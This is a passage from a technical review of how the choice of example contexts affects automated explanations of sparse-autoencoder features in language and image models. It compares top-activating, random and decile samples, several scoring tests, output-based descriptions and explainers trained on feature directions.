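The reversal may come from the difference between ranking and classifying. Suppose the explanation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature mentions only the bridge, and a weakly active snippet is about another landmark in San Francisco. In a detection test, the scorer will probably mark the snippet wrongly as inactive. In the embedding test, the snippet only has to be closer to "the Golden Gate Bridge" than random web text is, and it probably will be, so a narrow explanation lowers the score only a little. A long explanation that lists several possibilities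 may also make a less specific query.

The embedding score deserves less weight than fuzzing or detection. Its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32, about half of theirs. It also does badly on features that depend on grammar instead of topic. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study is active on words such as "plus", and its explanation mentions conjunctions and logical operators. This explanation scored 0.73 when the scorer predicted activations token by token, but its embedding score was 0.43, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. Still, the reversal shows that the evidence against top examples depends on the test.

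### Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions

Paulo and colleagues also broke the accuracy down by activation decile. Explanations from top examples were more accurate than those from the wider samples on inactive contexts, but less accurate on activating ones. Both kinds of explanation lost accuracy as activations weakened, but those from top examples lost it faster.

The overall score partly hides this trade-off, because a gain in specificity can cancel a loss in sensitivity. Suppose an explanation from random examples has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.78, and one from top examples has 0.60 and 0.84. Their detection scores are 0.74 and 0.72, like the medians in the table, but the explanations make quite different errors. So someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms can't conclude from the median scores that random examples are better.

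### The "buffer" feature and the food feature

Two features show that both top-activating and random examples can lead to poor explanations. Feature 209 in layer 8 is active on text about buffers. Given the top examples, the explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects, whether as a physical barrier, in chemistry or in data processing. Given random examples, it described buffers and zones of separation, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television character.

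The wider explanation scored 0.93 for detection and 0.95 for fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for the narrow one. If the narrow explanation matched no inactive contexts, its detection score would imply a sensitivity of 0.48. Random web text rarely mentions buffers, so the true sensitivity is probably close to that, which would mean that about half of the feature's activating contexts fall outside the narrow concept. The feature may respond partly to the letters "buff", not only to the idea of separation, which a reader could not have guessed from the top examples.

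Feature 293 in layer 32 shows the opposite problem. The explanation from top examples describes food and events involving food, including leftovers, eating, serving and storing. The one from random examples describes tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Almost any English sentence has such tokens, so this explanation is nearly useless. It scored 0.54 for detection and 0.57 for fuzzing, while the food explanation scored 0.89 on both.

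The scores suggest that the explainer probably had plenty of evidence about food in the random sample but failed to use it, rather than that the weak examples had no clear subject. A detection score of 0.89 requires a sensitivity of at least 0.78, even if the scorer rejects every inactive context. The test contexts cover all deciles equally, so at least 78% of the feature's activating contexts fit the food explanation well enough for the scorer to recognise them. A random sample of 40 should contain about 31 such contexts.

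One possible reason is that the prompt draws attention to the marked tokens. If the feature is often active on small words in sentences about food, an explainer that concentrates on those words will describe prepositions and articles. The strongest examples may just make the topic harder to overlook. In that case, a better explainer, or instructions to read the whole snippet before focusing on the marked tokens, might fix the explanation without changing the sample.

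For "buffer", no such instruction would help an explainer that reads only top examples, because those examples lack the necessary information. This failure is harder to fix than overlooking a pattern in a wide sample, because an explainer can still find the overlooked pattern on a second attempt.

A researcher could guard against both failures by writing one explanation from top examples and another from random ones, scoring both, and keeping the better one. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 features, so scoring two explanations for each of 131,000 features would cost about $1,540. The researcher should then score the chosen explanation again on new test contexts, because picking the higher of two scores favours scores that were raised by chance.

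Paulo and colleagues present these features as illustrations and don't estimate how common each failure is. The wider sample raises the detection score by 0.19 for "buffer" and lowers it by 0.35 for food. The median difference is much smaller, at 0.02, so large gains and losses on individual features may be cancelling out. Checking this would require the difference between the two scores for each feature, which the medians and quartiles don't give.

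### How large the effect is

Scores vary much more between features than between sampling rules. In fuzzing, the scores for the middle half of features span 0.18 under random sampling, six times the difference between the median scores for random and top-activating examples.

Chance could also explain part of the gap. With 500 features and this much spread, random variation would typically change the difference between two medians by about 0.01, or somewhat less because the rules share the same features. The fuzzing gap of 0.03 to 0.04 is therefore probably real, but the detection gap of 0.02 is less certain. The 0.01 difference between random and quantile samples in fuzzing means very little. Paulo and colleagues report 0.76 instead of 0.77 in other experiments that appear to use their standard settings.

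Several other choices change the scores about as much:

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples to quantiles | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| 10 examples to 40 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer to Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Activations left out of the prompt to included | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Autoencoder with 16,000 features to 131,000 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

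Switching from top examples to quantiles helps about as much as increasing the number of examples from ten to 40. The embedding score also rose, from 0.64 with ten examples to 0.68 with 40, and stayed at 0.68 with 60.

When the ten examples came from quantiles, as in the pipeline's usual procedure, they did about as well as the top sample, with 0.73 in fuzzing for both, and 0.71 and 0.72 in detection. Researchers who can read only a few examples could therefore compensate by spreading them more widely. A better explainer seems to help only up to a point. Explanations by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within 0.01 of Llama 3.1 70B's in both fuzzing and detection, as did explanations that people wrote for 100 features.

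### Are random and decile samples open to different criticisms?

Paulo and colleagues criticise the two wide rules separately. They write that explanations from random samples cover more varied contexts, sometimes at the expense of the strongest ones, and that explanations from decile samples can be too broad to be meaningful. A reader might conclude that random sampling avoids the vagueness of decile sampling.

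This is unlikely, because on average the two rules produce the same mix of strong and weak examples. The food explanation, the clearest case of vagueness in the study, came from random examples. Elsewhere, Paulo and colleagues attribute overly broad explanations to sampling from the whole distribution, which both rules do.

If anything, decile samples should produce vague explanations slightly less often, because they always give the explainer a few examples from the top decile. The quantile medians are equal or higher on all three tests, but by no more than 0.02.

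The rules could differ more if a program displayed the examples differently, for instance by sorting decile samples from strong to weak and shuffling random ones. The explainer could then see how the subject changes with strength only in the decile samples. The order and labels would cause that difference, not the sampling rule, and a researcher could sort the random examples too.

### Evidence from other comparisons

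Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues changed both the corpus size and the sampling rule, and Kopf and colleagues used a test that rewards strong activations.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, present four scores that could separate the effects of sampling rules, although their own explainer reads only top-activating examples:

- Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
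- Responsiveness measures whether real text that contains the described concept activates the feature more than real text that doesn't.
- Purity measures whether the concept accounts for the feature's strong activations, or other concepts cause some of them too.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

These scores can disagree about the same description. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". The feature's strongly activating texts contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because someone who writes new texts about belts will mostly write about clothing.

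A description can do well on any of these scores without covering weak activations. The hypothetical narrow explanation, which fits only the strongest tenth of activating contexts, scores 0.55 in a detection test with equal numbers from every decile. But it would get perfect scores for responsiveness and purity, because all text that fits it activates the feature more strongly than text that doesn't. A ranking test, like the embedding score, can therefore hide the main weakness of top examples.

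Puri and colleagues compared two sets of feature descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi and colleagues had produced the first set with an explainer trained to do well in simulation tests. Puri and colleagues produced the second from top examples with their own prompts, and it had slightly lower clarity but considerably higher responsiveness and purity. In the first set, the 10% of features with the best simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the average feature, and worse purity. A sampling rule that does better than others on one score may therefore do worse on another, even when the test contexts are well chosen.

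### Top images with and without contrast

Adding inactive examples may help more than changing which active ones the explainer sees. *From Activation to Intervention* tests this on features of two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Its judge sees a feature's top-activating images, with or without the least-activating ones. For each dataset and model, the researchers tested 1,000 features, each on five pairs of new images. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the image with the higher activation. Guessing would give 50%.

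| Dataset | DINOv3, top only | DINOv3, both kinds | SigLIP 2, top only | SigLIP 2, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (bird species) | 66.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 67.9 |
| CUB (bird species) | 64.3 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Cars (car models) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 65.5 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet (varied objects) | 74.7 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 73.5 |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases, by about four to seven points on birds and cars and by about two points on ImageNet. The difference is probably due to how similar the images in each dataset are. All the images in a bird dataset show birds, so the top images of a feature for pale tail feathers share many properties unrelated to tails. Images that don't activate the feature show which of these properties are irrelevant. ImageNet contains many kinds of objects, so the subject is often clear from the top images alone.

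The test pairs make this kind of contrast especially useful. The researchers chose pairs that are similar according to the image model but differ greatly in activation, with the weaker image's activation at most 15% of the stronger one's. The judge therefore has to identify the specific property, as it would with hard negatives. But the pairs don't test whether a description covers weak activations, because the stronger image always ranks high among the feature's activations. The prompt with both kinds of image also contains more images, which might account for part of the gain.

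In the main experiment, the judge looks at the example images directly. A smaller experiment with 200 features of DINOv3 on bird images also tested written descriptions. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.3% when the model that wrote the description saw both kinds of image, and from 63.4% to 69.4% when the judge saw both kinds itself. Written descriptions therefore kept most of the benefit.

These gains aren't directly comparable to the 0.02 to 0.04 found for text features, because the tests are too different. But they suggest that a study of sampling rules should include a condition with inactive examples. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only activating contexts, so even their best rule couldn't show it where a feature stops being active.

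Contrast can also fail when two properties nearly always occur together. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found features that respond to a background, such as dense branches, but whose top images usually contain an animal. They examined the 300 features where descriptions from top images and descriptions from their own method differed most in how well they matched the active part of the image. For one of their two image models, 125 of the descriptions from top images named an animal although the feature responded to the background. When the researchers covered everything outside the active area, the number fell to 19.

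Those 300 features are not typical, but sampling differently would do little to prevent the mistake. If birds appear in most pictures of branches, a random nonzero sample will contain birds too. Marking the active area helps much more.

The researchers' own method needs no example images. They give a blank white image to a model that processes both images and text, add the feature's direction to the image model's internal activity, and ask what is in the picture. This avoided the animal mistake completely but was less accurate overall. Generated images of the described concept ranked above unrelated ones 66% of the time, compared with 78% for descriptions from the top five images. Using both the top images and the added direction gave 83%.

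### Features better described by their effect

Some features can't be described simply in terms of the text that activates them, whichever examples the explainer is given. The feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation is active wherever such words are likely to come next. To describe those contexts, an explainer would have to work out why the model predicts a word about reputation in each one, and the reasons may have little in common.

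Paulo and colleagues therefore tried a different kind of explanation. They took prompts that activate a feature, cut each one off at the first active token, and strengthened the feature there. They gave the explainer ten prompts and the tokens whose probability increased most, and it described what the feature promotes. If the tokens include "one", "10" and "40", for example, the explanation might be "numbers".

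To test an explanation, they had the model continue other prompts with and without the change. A second model then judged how likely the explanation was, given each continuation:

$$S = E\big[\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{changed text})\big] - E\big[\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

The score is high if the changed continuations make the explanation much more likely. It also depends on how strongly the researchers change the feature, because a very large change can make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. They therefore compared features only at equal strength, measured by how much the change shifted the model's next-token predictions.

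In layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. The correlation was weak, so a poor explanation from examples isn't enough to show that a feature is best described by its effect. Still, many features that examples didn't explain well had a clear effect on the output. Effects were easier to explain in later layers, as one would expect closer to the model's output.

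Sampling still plays a small part here, because the prompts came in equal numbers from five activation levels and a feature's effect can depend on the text it is added to. But the researchers set the strength of the change themselves, so the strength of the original activation matters less.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares explanations from top examples with explanations from two output-based methods. VocabProj finds the words that the feature's direction promotes, without running the model on any text. TokenChange strengthens the feature while the model processes text and records which tokens become more likely. According to a summary of the study, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, both methods consistently did better than top examples on tests of the feature's effect, and often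 did nearly as well on tests of what activates it. Both methods also need much less computing time.

Combining the three methods gave the best results on both kinds of test. The descriptions probably complement each other, since output-based descriptions are often more abstract versions of example-based ones. The comparison used only top examples, so it doesn't show how much a wider sample would have added.

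### Explaining a feature from its direction

Two methods from 2026 train a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone. The trained model needs no examples, so there is no sampling rule to choose, but training it still depends on examples.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the feature's direction to a language model's internal activity while the model reads a fixed instruction, and trains the later layers to produce an explanation. The training explanations come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of autoencoder features. Language models wrote these explanations from top-activating texts, and the researchers kept only those that seemed specific and well supported.

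The best model, based on Gemma 3 27B and trained on 48,000 features, gave an explanation that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of new features that met the same quality standard. Before training, agreement was below 2%. Agreement was only 27% with a much later layer of the same model and half as many training features, and it was also lower for smaller models.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't establish that an explanation is right. If the top examples of the "buffer" feature led to a narrow reference explanation, the trained model would get credit for repeating the mistake and lose credit for mentioning "Buffy". The method avoids collecting new examples, but it probably inherits some of the bias of top-k samples. Training the model on explanations written from random nonzero samples might change what it learns to describe.

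The trained model doesn't always repeat Neuronpedia's wording, though. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation was about lasting or eternal states, while the trained model answered "forever", the word that activates the feature most strongly in a wide variety of contexts. The direction seems to carry some information that Neuronpedia's explanation omitted or replaced with something more general.

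*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts similarly, by training an explainer on Neuronpedia explanations, but then uses the feature's activations to correct it. The trained model writes several candidate explanations for a feature, and another language model writes texts that fit each one. Each candidate's score is the highest activation its texts produce. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write high-scoring explanations and less likely to write plausible ones that score lower. The researchers repeat this step once with the improved model.

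In two layers of each of three language models, texts written from the resulting explanations activated the feature more often than texts written from Neuronpedia's. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 46% for the new explanations, 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 40% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new explanations were also more specific. In one example, the default explanation mentioned web development and coding syntax in general, while the new one named the Dart programming language and particular parts of its libraries.

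The reward strongly favours the top of the activation range because it counts only the highest activation among the texts written from an explanation. An explanation that produces one text with an activation of 9 and nine with zero scores higher than one whose ten texts all have activations of 6. The reward doesn't penalise an explanation for missing weak activations, so training may reproduce the narrowness of top examples even after correcting their errors.

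One of the published examples may show this. The new explanation describes film titles containing "Hates", and a text with three such invented titles reached an activation of 12.4, compared with a maximum of 3.0 among the examples stored on Neuronpedia. He et al. take this as evidence that they found the true trigger. The result is good evidence that the word or the titles activate the feature strongly. But the text is very different from the stored examples, and its high activation doesn't show what the feature usually responds to. A detection test with activating contexts from every decile would show that.
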